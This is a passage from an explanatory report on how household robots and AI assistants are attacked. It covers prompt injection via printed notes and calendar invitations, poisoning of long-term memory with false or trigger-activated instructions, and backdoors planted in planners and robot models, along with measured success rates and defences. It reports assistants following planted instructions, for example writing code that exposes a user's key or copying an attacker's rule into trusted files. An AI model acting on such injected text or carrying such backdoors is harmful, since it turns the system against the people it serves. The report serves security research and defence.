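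An intruder might still prefer false readings because they leave a plausible record. If they keep the pill-box robot in the kitchen at nine, its log will show that there were obstacles all around it and that the planner stopped, as it should when the way is blocked.

### A calendar invitation that opened a window

In *Invitation Is All You Need!*, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025) remotely attacked Google's Gemini assistant, which controlled real devices in an apartment. They sent calendar invitations with instructions in the titles to their own accounts. When the user later asked Gemini about upcoming events, it opened windows, switched on a boiler or turned on lights. The study involved no robot, but a malicious instruction could reach a robot with calendar access in the same way.

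Gemini had protections that should have made this difficult. A central language model planned each request, and separate agents handled the calendar, email and smart-home devices. Only the central model could start an agent, so the calendar agent couldn't call the smart-home agent. But the calendar agent returned the event titles to the central model, because the user had asked for them. The malicious title imitated the end of the event list and the beginning of a new set of instructions. It also included an instruction to wait until the user typed an everyday reply, such as a thank-you. The central model then started the smart-home agent during the user's next turn, after the calendar request had finished.

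The attacker needed the victim's email address and an ordinary computer. Google Calendar settings also mattered, because users could let the calendar show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only after they had responded by email. The stricter settings would stop many strangers, but not a former partner or a colleague who was already a known sender. According to *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026), a later analysis of such attacks, the instruction takes effect only if the user's question about their events retrieves the malicious entry, which isn't guaranteed.

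The study's headline figure of 73% is the share of threats that the researchers rated as high risk or worse, though news reports and later papers could easily mistake it for an attack success rate. The researchers scored each threat for likelihood, using factors such as the equipment and skill required, and for its worst financial, operational, safety or privacy effect. They rated opening windows as critical because burglars could climb in and outsiders could photograph the occupants. They rated attacks on the boiler and the lights as high. The paper's text lists 14 threats, ten of them (71%) in the high-to-critical range. Its summary table has a separate entry for starting a video call by email, which brings the count to 11 out of 15, or 73%. The researchers filmed the attacks working but did not report how many attempts failed.

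Nassi and colleagues reported their findings to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement it later supplied for the paper, Google said it had expanded the use of confirmations, so that risky operations involving device control, private data or several applications would require the user's explicit approval. It said it had also improved its handling of suspicious links and added a classifier to detect malicious instructions. Google reran the original attacks and many variations internally and said the tests confirmed its defences were robust, but it gave no success rates. It also described the attacks as theoretical, although the researchers had recorded them on video.

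The same method could work without a chosen victim. Nassi and colleagues warn that someone could create a fake restaurant on Google Maps with an instruction in its name and wait for assistants to retrieve it when people ask where to eat, though they did not test this.

### What limits attacks through text

A camera has to capture the words clearly. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026) found that attacks on vision-language models became much more successful as letters grew from 6 pixels to 10 or 12, after which larger letters made little difference. In simulated tests, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that success dropped sharply when the text was rotated by 45 degrees, but much less when the camera viewed it from up to 60 degrees to the side.

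A leaflet lying at an angle across the room may therefore have no effect. But household robots pick things up, and one that unpacks the parcel will have the leaflet within arm's reach.

Typed instructions don't have to be legible to a camera. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, GPT-4o was about five times as likely to follow an attack in typed text as the same attack in an image, whereas Qwen3-VL and Mistral's model were about equally vulnerable to both. *When Prompts Control Robots* inserted its notices directly as text, so it describes its success rates as an upper limit. Calendar entries and messages, however, do reach the robot as typed text.

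Once the words reach the planner, the attack works only if the planner acts on them. Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues tested this in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper* (2026), using a sorting task that resembles a household chore. They photographed plastic fruit and vegetables, three coloured baskets and a printed note in a robot arm's workspace. The model received an order to put a fruit in the blue basket, or a rule that led to the same result. It had to name the item and the basket, but the arm didn't move. An attack counted as successful if the model's choice matched the note's instruction.

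The researchers tried 20 notes and three phrasings of the order. The ranges below show how the results varied between phrasings:

| Type of note | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary label, such as a name for a basket | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| New sorting rule | 0–20.0% | 0–38.0% | 0–6.0% |
| Message claiming to come from the system, an operator or a safety authority | 56.7–80.0% | 62.7–80.0% | 6.0–13.3% |
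| Contradiction of the order | 20.0–40.0% | 22.7–46.7% | 5.3–9.3% |
| All notes and phrasings | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |

Notes that claimed authority often changed the result, but ordinary labels never did. A new sorting rule worked only when the owner's order also contained a rule, which suggests that more detailed instructions can sometimes give an attacker more to rewrite.

In 99.9% of successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. Samarakoon and colleagues conclude that the models knowingly deferred to it. This is plausible, but the prompt asked each model to choose first and then explain, so the explanation may be an after-the-fact justification.

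They also argue that Qwen3-VL resisted mainly because it paid less attention to the notes, and that it complied whenever it mentioned one. The second claim is contradicted by their own percentages, which imply that Qwen3-VL mentioned and rejected the note in about 345 trials and followed it in about 90. It therefore complied in roughly 21% of the trials where it mentioned the note, compared with 58% for Gemini and 77% for GPT-4o. Qwen3-VL often didn't mention the notes, but it also seems to have been better at refusing them.

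The leaflet contains no claim of authority and no order, so it looks most like the labels that always failed. However, one of the successful notes also falsely stated that a calibration update had put the blue basket out of use. It succeeded in 89% of trials with GPT-4o and 82% with Gemini, but only 3% with Qwen3-VL. The man also asks for his pill box without saying where it is, so a planner has to get the location from another source. Every order in the sorting task specified the right basket or a rule for choosing it, so the experiment can't show how often a planner would rely on a printed claim for a detail missing from the request.

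## How can one planted instruction keep working after its source is gone?

The man throws the leaflet away on Monday, but the robot has already saved the leaflet's claim in its long-term memory, so it still drives to the hall cupboard at nine on Thursday. A label on a shelf can influence the robot only while the camera has it in view, whereas an attacker who gets a sentence into the robot's memory may need to succeed only once.

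Most experiments on this used software assistants that handle email, documents and code, rather than robots. But these assistants save and retrieve text in much the same way as the simulated home robots with memory described earlier.

### How a sentence gets into memory

Some assistants keep a short list of facts about the user and give the model the whole list in every session. Others keep a larger store and search it for entries that fit the current request. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) sorts stored memories into facts, records of past tasks, and procedures (saved sequences of steps). A poisoned procedure is the most dangerous because the agent follows it directly, whereas a fact only informs its reasoning.

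They also identify four routes by which text gets into the store. The last column applies each one to the pill box:

| Route | What starts the write | What decides the content | How the leaflet's claim could get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A command to remember something | The command | The leaflet tells the robot to remember the new location |
| Standing policy | New information arrives, and the developer has told the model to save anything useful | The model's judgement | The robot reads a plain statement and saves it as a household fact |
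| Compaction | The session ends, or the model's input fills up | The model's summary | The claim appears on a leaflet, a label and a message, and the summary keeps it |
| Learning a procedure | The agent finishes a task that seems worth repeating | The model's judgement | The robot goes to the hall cupboard once and saves the trip as the way to fetch the pills |

An attacker can make an instruction more likely to survive compaction by repeating it, because the summarising model tends to treat repetition as a sign of importance. The attacker can also pad the text until it fills the model's input, which triggers compaction while the text is still there. Some agents revise their learned procedures after each use and count any step that ran without an error as confirmed, so a planted step becomes more established each time the agent runs it.

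The leaflet best fits the second route, since it contains no command to remember anything.

Dash and colleagues tested these kinds of attacks on two agent programs, OpenClaw and Hermes. The average success rate was 50.5%, with success defined as getting the planted content, or a paraphrase of it, into the memory store. Agents designed to write and retrieve memories more readily were easier to exploit. A household robot meant to learn its owner's habits would be that sort of agent.

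### Why the entry looks like the robot's own knowledge

On Monday the planner receives the claim as words on a piece of paper, perhaps labeled as text from the camera. The robot may save only a short statement that the pill box is in the hall cupboard. Dash and colleagues found no robust mechanism in current systems for tracking provenance, a record of the channel each entry came through. On Thursday, the retrieved entry has the same form as something the man told the robot himself.

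A model may also trust a planted instruction more when it returns as a memory. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Trojan Hippo*, explain that software typically puts retrieved memories into the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the model's input. Developers train models to trust the system prompt more than text from a web page or an email. A defence that makes a model wary of outside text can therefore miss the same text when it comes back as a memory, and training that strengthens trust in the system prompt can help the attacker.

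Sometimes the attacker also gives the instruction a false origin. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), an email was disguised as a routine note from the owner to himself. An OpenClaw agent running on GPT-5.4 copied the email's contents into the owner's permanent profile. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes the general risk that an agent will keep an outsider's instruction as a rule or preference and apply it in a later session.

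Before these studies, in 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated an attack he called SpAIware, in which a memory planted in ChatGPT made it leak later conversations. Piet and colleagues describe the early demonstrations, against ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, as mostly proofs of concept that surfaced briefly before the companies patched them. The demonstrations did not establish how often such attacks work.

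### Written, retrieved, acted on

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, break the attack into three conditions. Suppose the assistant has a memory store *M*, and the user asks question *q* about a document *d* in which the attacker has hidden some text. The attack needs all three of these:

1. The memory writer *W* saves the attacker's false memory *m*: *m* ∈ *W*(*q*, *d*, *M*).
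2. In a later session with a new request *U*′, the retrieval software *R* selects it from the updated store *M*′: *m* ∈ *R*(*U*′, *M*′).
3. The model *G* produces a response *y* = *G*(*U*′, *R*(*U*′, *M*′)) that serves the attacker's goal.

The attacker controls only part of *d*. He can't read the memory store or take part in the later conversation.

To test the first condition, the researchers paired 700 false memories with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code. Of these memories, 500 concerned the user's preferences, beliefs or personal details, and 200 were meant to change what an agent does with its tools. The researchers used one language model to generate wordings for the hidden text and a second to explain why attempts failed. This search produced a single template into which any false memory could be inserted.

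For the other two conditions, the researchers put false memories into the store themselves, so that a model that rarely saved them would still get a fair number of trials. Half of the later tasks were related to the false memory and half were not. For the agent tasks they used a simulated OpenClaw environment, and a language model judged whether the agent had performed or attempted the planted action. The last two columns below cover related agent tasks only:

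| Model | Written: preferences and beliefs | Written: agent actions | Retrieved | Acted on, once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 97.0% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 91.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 6.5% | 94% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 67.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 81.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2% | 88.5% | 95% | 80% |

The paper's abstract reports that 60–89% of retrieved memories led to the attacker's action, but its introduction gives the same range as the rate of retrieval. The results tables support the abstract, but only for related tasks. On unrelated tasks, the models acted on 6% to 17% of the memories.

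Claude Sonnet 4.6 did well mainly because it seldom saved memories about agent actions. Once such a memory was stored and retrieved during a related task, the model acted on it 60% of the time. It was also much less resistant to false preferences, which look more like things a user might want an assistant to remember. The leaflet's claim about the pill box is closer to a false preference than to an order to copy files to a stranger's server.

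The false memories were written so often partly because the researchers had optimised the hidden text. They also tried a simpler attack, which put the false memory in a made-up user review at the end of the document. For preferences and beliefs, this worked no more than 4.2% of the time with the GPT models and never with Sonnet, but 62% to 79% of the time with the other three models. An unoptimised sentence on a leaflet might work no better than the review.

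The writing rate also depends on which part of the assistant decides what to save. In the assistants covered by the table, the model that reads the document decides. In others, a separate program follows the conversation and picks out the memories. With a separate program, the writing rate for preferences and beliefs fell from 99.8% to 75.0% with GPT-5.5 and from 64.2% to 13.6% with Sonnet. Pulipaka and colleagues attribute the drop to an added step. The model has to include the false claim in its reply, and then the program has to select it.

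The researchers also tried the attack by hand on the ordinary web versions of ChatGPT and Claude, and it planted the memory in 24 of 25 cases on each. They chose these cases from attacks that had already succeeded, so the result doesn't contradict the 6.5% for Claude in the table. The test shows that the attack works on real products, but not how often a new attempt would succeed.

### How the right moment brings the memory back

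A false memory does nothing until the software retrieves it. To produce the retrieval rates in the table, a separate language model picked the memories that seemed useful for each request. It picked the poisoned memory for 94% to 98% of related agent tasks and 13% to 18% of unrelated ones.

The simulated home robots searched by similarity of wording, which was less selective. Pulipaka and colleagues mixed each false memory with 40 to 60 others and retrieved the five closest matches to each request. False memories about agent actions came back at least 98% of the time, even for unrelated requests. False preferences and beliefs came back for only 3% to 6% of unrelated requests. The researchers think the memories about actions came back so often because requests to an agent generally resemble instructions about an agent's work.

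An attacker can improve his chances by guessing what the user will ask. The researchers had a language model reword each false memory while keeping its meaning, and scored the versions by their average similarity to a set of likely requests:

score(*m*) = (1/*n*) Σ sim(*e*(*m*), *e*(*qᵢ*))

Here *q*₁ to *qₙ* are the likely requests, *e* turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and sim measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. The leaflet hardly needs this formula, because any sentence that says where the pill box is will resemble a request to fetch it.

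The models were most likely to use a false memory when it looked like helpful background, such as a preference or a constraint, because they could follow it and still appear to do what the user had asked. Agents carried out the planted action more often in smart-home trials (32 of 54, or 59%) than across all areas (45.5%), counting related and unrelated tasks together.

Pulipaka and colleagues report how often whole attacks succeeded, from document to later behaviour. For related requests, success rates ranged across models from 41.0% to 73.9% for preferences and beliefs and from 3.0% to 66.0% for agent actions. For unrelated requests, the rate never exceeded 5%.

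### A month with the pill-box robot

These rates are for a single later session, but a household robot works every day. The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that what happens on one day has no effect on the next.

Suppose there is a 0.9 chance that the robot saves the leaflet's claim. On any given day there is a 0.1 chance that it retrieves the claim, and if it does, a 0.6 chance that it acts on it. The chance of a bad action on one day, once the claim is in memory, is 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. The chance of at least one in 30 days is:

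0.9 × (1 − 0.94³⁰) ≈ 0.76

So a memory that causes trouble on only 6% of days still has about a 76% chance of causing trouble within a month. The 0.9 counts once because the robot has to save the claim only once, so the total chance from this one leaflet can't rise above 90%, however long the man keeps the robot.

A retrieval rate of 0.1 might suit a fact that is relevant now and then. The man takes his pills every night, so a search for similar memories could find the claim almost every time. If the daily chance of retrieval were 0.95, the robot would have an 83% chance of going to the wrong place at least once in the first three nights.

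The assumption of independent days is the weakest part of the example. The robot's memory on Tuesday includes whatever it did on Monday.

### What happens over many sessions

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed a planted instruction through long series of tasks. They gave an agent simulated office, travel, banking and messaging work, one task per session, and added the instruction to a single piece of outside text in the first session. They then continued with ordinary tasks, checking the agent's memory along the way. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and used each of five published memory systems in turn.

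The middle columns below come from tasks of one kind, with an empty memory at the start and an instruction that the researchers had optimised for each memory system. For the last two columns, they first filled the memory with about 48 harmless conversations and then mixed tasks of all four kinds:

| Memory system | What it stores | Written | Retrieved in later tasks | Carried out in later tasks | Retrieved, full memory | Carried out, full memory |
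|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 38.0% | 4.7% |
| Graphiti | Graph of people, things and relations | 100.0% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 5.3% | 1.5% |
| Letta | Layers, with a core that is always present | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 7.9% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 44.2% | 5.3% |

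The planted instruction seldom failed because a system hadn't stored it. In one Graphiti run that the researchers inspected, the system had kept the planted text word for word, but its search returned short statements about relations that left the text out. Mem0 was the only system that often failed to store the instruction, possibly because it reduces each session to a few facts. Reducing sessions this way would protect less against the leaflet, whose claim is already a short fact.

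A full memory weakened the attack in every system, and the mix of tasks doesn't fully explain this. On mixed tasks, Letta retrieved the planted instruction for 55.7% of later tasks without the 48 conversations and 7.9% with them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the older material influenced what Letta promoted to its core. Planting the instruction halfway through a series of tasks instead of at the start generally reduced its effect, and Letta again showed the largest drop. A robot in its first week may therefore be easier to poison than one that has served the same household for a year.

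When the memory started empty, time alone was less reliable at stopping the instruction. In four of the systems, the agent carried it out less often over successive sessions. With Letta, the rate stayed at around 15% of mixed tasks even more than 30 sessions later, because Letta loads its core memory into every session, relevant or not.

The results also provide a check on the assumption of independent days. With Letta, the agent carried out the instruction in 46.3% of later tasks of one kind. If the tasks had been independent, even the shortest series, with two later tasks, would have had a 71% chance of at least one bad action, and longer series would have been almost certain to have one. The actual share of series with at least one was 50.5%. The instruction never took effect in roughly half of the series, and it must have taken effect repeatedly in many of the others. Differences between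 the four types of work could explain some of this pattern, since the attack worked better on some than on others.

If home robots behave the same way, the chance of any trouble is lower than the 76% in the example, and that figure doesn't show how bad the trouble would be. Some robots would never go to the hall cupboard, while others would go there night after night.

### How poison renews itself

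Such streaks happen partly because an agent saves its own behaviour to memory. If the robot goes to the hall cupboard on Tuesday, it may save a record of the trip. On Wednesday, its software may retrieve both the original claim and that record, which looks like a precedent. Yang and colleagues found these later copies in all five systems. With the optimised instructions, 37% to 63% of the tasks in which the agent retrieved poisoned entries involved at least one that it had written or rewritten after the attack. Several entries that agree may also make the instruction look like an established requirement.

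Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) observed something similar in programming assistants in *Bad Memory*. They tested Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which keep instructions and notes in plain text files, and ran each condition only ten times. In one test, they planted a rule in such a file telling the agent to add code that would expose the user's private security key. Claude Haiku 4.5 complied in six of ten first sessions and all ten later ones. By then, a program from the first session already contained the code, and the model seemed to treat it as normal for the project.

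The stronger Claude Opus 4.7 refused every time, but it left the rule in the file in all ten trials. Each refusal therefore protected only that session, and the next one might run on a weaker model. Another planted instruction was to install an outdated software package. GPT-5.2 never carried it out, but copied it into the file that the assistant trusts most.

Haiku followed the instruction to install the package in eight of ten first sessions and in one of ten later ones. The rate fell because the package was already installed by then, so this drop is not an improvement.

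The same study contains the best evidence that the first step can be hard. The researchers tried to use outside text to make the assistants overwrite their own instruction files, but the attempts didn't easily succeed. They attributed this to the assistants treating those files as more privileged than other text. This was only an initial exploration, with no published success rates, and the researchers then planted the text themselves. But it suggests that the very high writing rates in *Hidden in Memory* depend on a kind of memory that assistants are supposed to update often with casual facts about the user, such as the location of a pill box.

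### Instructions that wait for a trigger

Attackers can also write an instruction that stays inactive until a particular topic comes up. Piet and colleagues built a simulated email assistant and sent it one malicious email. The email planted an instruction to wait until the user talked about money, health, tax, legal affairs or identity documents, and then to email the details to the attacker. Depending on the type of memory, the assistant sent the details in up to 100% of attacks with Gemini 3.1 Pro and up to 85% with GPT-5-mini. Some planted instructions still worked after 100 harmless sessions.

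These results are for an attacker who knows the assistant's standing instructions and the design of its memory. The researchers optimised a separate email for each topic and type of memory, and tested each one on only four new conversations. An attacker who practised on an identical home robot would not learn what a particular household's robot has stored in its memory.

An instruction that waits for a trigger is also more fragile, because the robot has to retrieve the trigger and the action together. Some memory systems split text into pieces of a few hundred characters, and a search may return the piece that mentions tax without the piece that says where to send it. The leaflet's claim avoids this problem because it fits in one short sentence, and the nightly request for pills serves as its trigger, so the attacker doesn't have to write one.

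### A home robot's map is a memory too

Robots also remember where things are. *Not What You Asked For*, the simulator study of misleading stickers, shows how a false entry in that memory can lead to a physical action. It used HomeRobot, a test in which a simulated robot has to find an object in a furnished home and carry it to a given place. The sticker showed only the object's name, so it planted an error rather than an instruction.

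As the robot moved around, it built a three-dimensional map out of 5-centimetre cubes and labelled the objects in it. A model called CLIP scored how well each object in view matched the name of the object the robot was looking for. The right object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and others between 0.17 and 0.25, so the researchers set the robot to accept any score of at least 0.28. CLIP also responds to printed words, so a sticker with the right name on it could score as high as the object itself. The robot then marked that spot on its map as the target, and the planner relied on the map without checking the label again.

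The robot picked up the wrong thing in 40 of 59 trials (67.8%). In 37 of the 40 it took the sticker, and in the other three it took a knife in front of the sticker. It delivered the wrong object in seven of the 40 trials. In the other 33 it carried the object to the destination but failed to put it down properly, a problem it also had in trials without a sticker.

The 59 trials came from a set of 1,199. The researchers left out every trial in which the robot couldn't reach the final placement without an attack, since a failure there wouldn't show whether the sticker worked. They placed each sticker closer to the robot's starting point than the real object. The standard HomeRobot software doesn't use CLIP and isn't vulnerable to this attack, so the researchers added CLIP to represent other robots that rely on such models.

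The study is weaker evidence of lasting memory than it first appears. In several trials the robot noticed the sticker, explored elsewhere for some seconds and then used the map to return to it. But the sticker was still in view when the robot reached for it. Nobody removed it to see whether the robot would go back to an empty spot, and the false label lasted only until the end of the trial. The map did let an early mistake steer later movements, but over a much shorter period than the days between the leaflet's arrival and the trip to the cupboard.

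A robot can also correct some false memories by looking, which an email assistant cannot do. If it opens the hall cupboard and finds no pill box, a well-designed memory would replace the false entry. But the robot can't check every claim this way. If the leaflet had said that the man now takes his pills at eleven instead of nine, the robot would go to the usual shelf two hours late, find the box there, and see nothing that contradicted its memory.

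## Can the malicious instruction be built into the robot's model?

Suppose the man notices the trips to the hall cupboard and resets his robot. The reset erases the robot's memory, including the leaflet's claim, but leaves the planner's model as the manufacturer delivered it. If the detour comes from a backdoor in that model, the reset won't stop it. The attacker puts the backdoor into the numbers that make up the model before the robot reaches the house.

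### How training creates a backdoor

A planner learns from examples that each pair a request with a correct list of steps. An attacker copies a few of these examples, adds a trigger to each copied request and replaces the correct steps with harmful ones, leaving most of the examples unchanged. The planner learns both kinds of example without conflict because ordinary requests never contain the trigger.

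Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues at Binghamton University did this to household planners in *MuTRAP* (2025), which they presented at IROS, a major robotics conference, in 2026. They put the attack in a soft prompt, a small add-on that adapts a language model to a particular job, and left the model itself unchanged. They assumed that a general model runs on a central server and that each robot adapts it with its own soft prompt. In their experiments, the soft prompt was 64 lists of numbers that the software puts in front of every request. It influences the model much as extra words would, but nobody can read it. The attacker either trains the soft prompt or supplies its training examples.

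The training looks for a soft prompt *P* that makes this sum as small as possible:

average of *L*(*F*(*P*, *x*), *y*) + average of *L*(*F*(*P*, *x*, *τ*), *yₜ*)

*F* is the unchanged language model, *x* a request, *y* its correct plan, *τ* the trigger and *yₜ* the harmful plan. *L* measures how far the model's output is from the plan the attacker wants in each case. The left half keeps the planner useful, and the right half trains it to produce the harmful plan.

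The researchers trained the model on 5,000 examples of household activities from VirtualHome, a simulated home. Each trigger was a made-up word, two tokens long, and a search program chose the words that worked best. For each trigger, the researchers added the word to 10% of the examples and replaced their plans with ones such as finding a knife, picking it up and cutting someone's hand. The attack's full name includes "multi-trigger" because any one of several such words sets it off.

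Other attacks need less poisoned data. *TrojanTO* (Dai, 2026) altered only 0.3% of the recorded sequences to plant backdoors in models that plan sequences of movements. The work did not involve household robots.

### How well the backdoored planners worked

An earlier version of the *MuTRAP* paper, which called the attack Robo-Troj, reports results for three open models, GPT2-Large, GPT-J-6B and Llama-2-7B. When the request contained either of two triggers, the attack success rate was between 99.6% and 100%. This rate is the share of harmful steps that appeared in the plan, so a planner that fetched the knife but didn't use it would score two-thirds. At rates this high, nearly every plan contained all the harmful steps. Without a trigger, harmful steps almost never appeared.

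The attack also worked with more triggers. The weakest trigger scored 97.5% in a model with 10 triggers and 98.1% in one with 20. When the researchers picked the trigger words by hand instead of searching for them, the weakest scored 86.7% and 84.7%. They could also give each trigger its own harmful plan, such as putting a cat on the stove, and both plans scored 99.1%.

To find out whether the backdoor spoiled normal planning, Al Nahian and colleagues ran plans for six activities in the VirtualHome simulator, with 65 to 128 trials of each and no trigger. These are the success rates for Llama-2-7B:

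| Activity | Trained on clean examples | Trained with the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Relax on sofa | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Read book | 91.4% | 69.9% |
| Pet cat | 78.4% | 83.1% |
| Work on computer | 96.9% | 61.5% |
| Turn on light | 41.2% | 58.8% |
| Watch TV | 4.7% | 50.8% |
| Average | 68.8% | 70.7% |

The researchers conclude from the averages that the attack is stealthy, though large gains and losses offset each other in those averages. A tester comparing the two models would notice that one had become much worse at working on a computer. But a robot maker who buys one finished add-on has no clean version to compare it with, and two training runs without an attack might also differ this much.

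The group also put a backdoored planner on a real robot, an industrial arm mounted on a Segway base. The table in front of it held toy fruit, a cutting board, a toy knife and a plastic hand. The request was to serve an apple and ended with a meaningless two-letter trigger. The robot put the apple on the board, picked up the knife and brought it down on the hand. In *Demo Videos of MuTRAP*, the same robot carries out a harmless plan without the trigger. The demonstration shows that a robot can execute such a plan, but it doesn't include a success rate.

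Al Nahian and colleagues predict that existing methods would struggle to detect or remove the backdoor, but they did not test any. One method masks random words in a request and checks whether the output changes, which could mean running extra checks on every request for as long as the robot is in use. Another suppresses the parts of a model that react abnormally, but a soft prompt is so small that this might ruin normal planning. If the maker learns of the backdoor, a simpler remedy is to throw away the soft prompt and train a new one on examples it trusts, since the language model on the server is clean.

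PROTEA, a separate defence by the same group, checks the planner's output step by step.

### Why acceptance tests pass

Before selling a robot, a manufacturer gives it test requests and checks the results. If each request has a probability *p* of containing the trigger, the chance that *n* requests all miss it is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose, for illustration, that one request in a million contains the trigger by accident. After 10,000 tests, there is a 99% chance that the trigger has never come up. The manufacturer would need about three million tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the trigger is a made-up word, it will almost never appear by accident, so no realistic number of ordinary requests will help.

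More triggers make accidental discovery somewhat more likely. With 20 triggers, each as rare as the one in the example, 10,000 tests would have an 18% chance of including at least one of them.

A better approach is to test the robot with strange requests. Al Nahian and colleagues measured how often a word that was not a trigger set off the harmful plan. With ten hand-picked triggers, this happened 71.6% of the time, apparently because the model had learned to react to any odd word in that position. With triggers from the search program, the rate fell to 2.5% for ten triggers and 1.6% for twenty. They present this as evidence of stealth, but a 2.5% rate is high enough to help a tester find the backdoor. If every odd word had an independent 2.5% chance of setting off the plan, testing 100 of them would have a 92% chance of exposing the backdoor. The true chance could be much lower, because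 a few unusual requests might account for most of the accidental activations.

An attacker can also prepare for such tests by training the model to ignore partial triggers. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) describes a backdoor in SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, that activates only when the robot starts in a particular pose and the camera image contains a faint pattern. About 58% of the frames in the poisoned recordings paired the full trigger with a failing action. The rest paired only part of the trigger with the correct action, so the model learned to respond only to the full trigger.

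Testers also have to recognise the harmful plan when they get it. A plan to cut a hand is obviously harmful, but if the backdoor sent the pill-box robot to the wrong cupboard, the tester would probably record an ordinary planning error and move on.

### When the trigger is an object in the room

A trigger can also be an object left in view, so nobody has to say or type anything. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024) used a yellow CD in *TrojanRobot*. They hid an extra vision-language model in robot arms, between the separate programs for planning and vision. The planner sent the vision program a list of objects to find, and if the CD was in view, the hidden model changed the order of the list before it arrived. In their demonstration, an arm told to put rubbish in a bin tried to put the bin in the rubbish.

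For one version, the researchers fine-tuned a small model on 270 examples, using iPhone photographs. For another, they did no training and gave GPT-4o a standing instruction to look for the trigger object. That version could also replace the owner's object with one the attacker chose. Neither version required access to the robot's own training data. However, an engineer can find an extra model by listing the software the robot runs, whereas a backdoor trained into an existing model leaves no separate component to find.

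In a vision-language-action model, the same network can recognize the trigger and produce the movement. *BadVLA* (2025) planted backdoors in one such model, OpenVLA, and tested them on simulated table-top tasks, with a red mug, a red stick or a block of altered pixels as the trigger. When the trigger was the pixel block, the model completed more than 95% of tasks without the block in view. With it in view, the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time, though success meant only that the robot failed its task. Results with the stick were almost as high.

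Later attacks let the attacker choose what the robot does instead. *AttackVLA* (2025) trained models to carry out a long sequence of movements chosen by the attacker when a certain object was in view and the instruction contained a matching phrase. *FlowHijack* (2026) lists a potted plant in the background and a person wearing a watch or a plaid shirt among its possible triggers. Unlike earlier visual triggers, these would not stand out to a person.

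A tester is more likely to come across a common object than a made-up word. If a red mug appears in one in 500 test scenes, a run of 1,000 tests has an 86% chance of including at least one mug. But the tester would probably see only two or three failures with a mug in view. If the robot failed as often as Figure's did in unfamiliar homes, the same run would also include about 440 ordinary failures. The tester would have to sort the failures by what was in view and would have no reason to start with mugs.

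An attacker may not need to influence the training. *FlipVLA* (2026) created a backdoor in GR00T N1.7, a robot model from Nvidia, by changing 68 bits, the ones and zeros that store the model. With a red mug in view, the original model completed 380 of 400 simulated tasks and the altered one completed 30. Without the mug, or with other objects in its place, the success rate changed by no more than 0.75 percentage points. The changes fell into two groups, and either group alone had almost no effect, so someone who examined each group separately would see a model that worked normally.

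*TMT* (2026) trained a detector on a model's internal activity during normal tasks, so that it would raise an alarm when the activity looked unusual. On simulated tasks it had not encountered before, the detector caught 100% of the runs with BadVLA's trigger. It caught 83.4% with GoBA, which uses a physical box to redirect the robot towards another goal, and 73.6% with DropVLA, which makes the gripper open. Against GoBA, it raised false alarms in 8.6% of normal runs. At that rate, a home robot that did ten chores a day would produce about six false alarms a week. In a small test with a real arm running π0.5, the detector caught every triggered run and raised no false alarms.

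*TMT* also describes removing a backdoor by retraining the model to act the same way whether or not the trigger is in view, which brought success on triggered tasks back to between 92.2% and 95.5%. But the retraining needs scenes that contain the trigger, so a manufacturer would first have to identify it. *TrustVLA* (2026) instead locates the suspicious patch in the camera image and masks it before the model chooses a movement. In its simulated examples the robot then finishes the job, but masking could cause problems if it hides an object the robot needs, such as a red mug the owner has asked for.

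### Who could supply the poisoned part

Whoever wrote the leaflet needed the man's postal address. A backdoor requires a place somewhere in the chain of companies and contributors behind the robot:

| Attacker's position | What he could alter | Related experiment |
|---|---|---|
| A firm that adapts a general model to household chores | The soft prompt or its training examples | *MuTRAP* |
| A contractor that assembles the robot's software | The modules and the connections between them | *TrojanRobot* |
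| A contributor to a collection of robot recordings | A small share of the recordings | GoBA |
| Someone who can write to the model's stored numbers | A few dozen bits | *FlipVLA* |
| An owner who shares a skill trained at home | The skill that others download | None of these |

Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the Binghamton researchers, argues in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that the first position is realistic. Many robotics companies don't train their own language models, so they may use one from a third party with more computing power or more knowledge of kitchens. His argument is plausible, but the *MuTRAP* experiments cover only open models that the researchers could adapt themselves. A company that uses a closed model through its normal text interface can't load a stranger's soft prompt into it.

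NORI's skill marketplace is a commercial example of the last row. In their survey *Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) list malicious adapters (small add-ons to a model) and compromised updates among the threats to robots. They also warn that a robot may store the result of a triggered action as legitimate experience. A backdoor could then leave false memories that might still mislead the robot after the manufacturer replaced the model.

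Manufacturers can detect some of these attacks with ordinary software security. A cryptographic fingerprint is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file changes. Comparing fingerprints would reveal *FlipVLA*'s 68-bit change in a stored model, but not a change an intruder made after the robot had loaded the model. It also wouldn't help if a supplier poisoned the model before computing the fingerprint.

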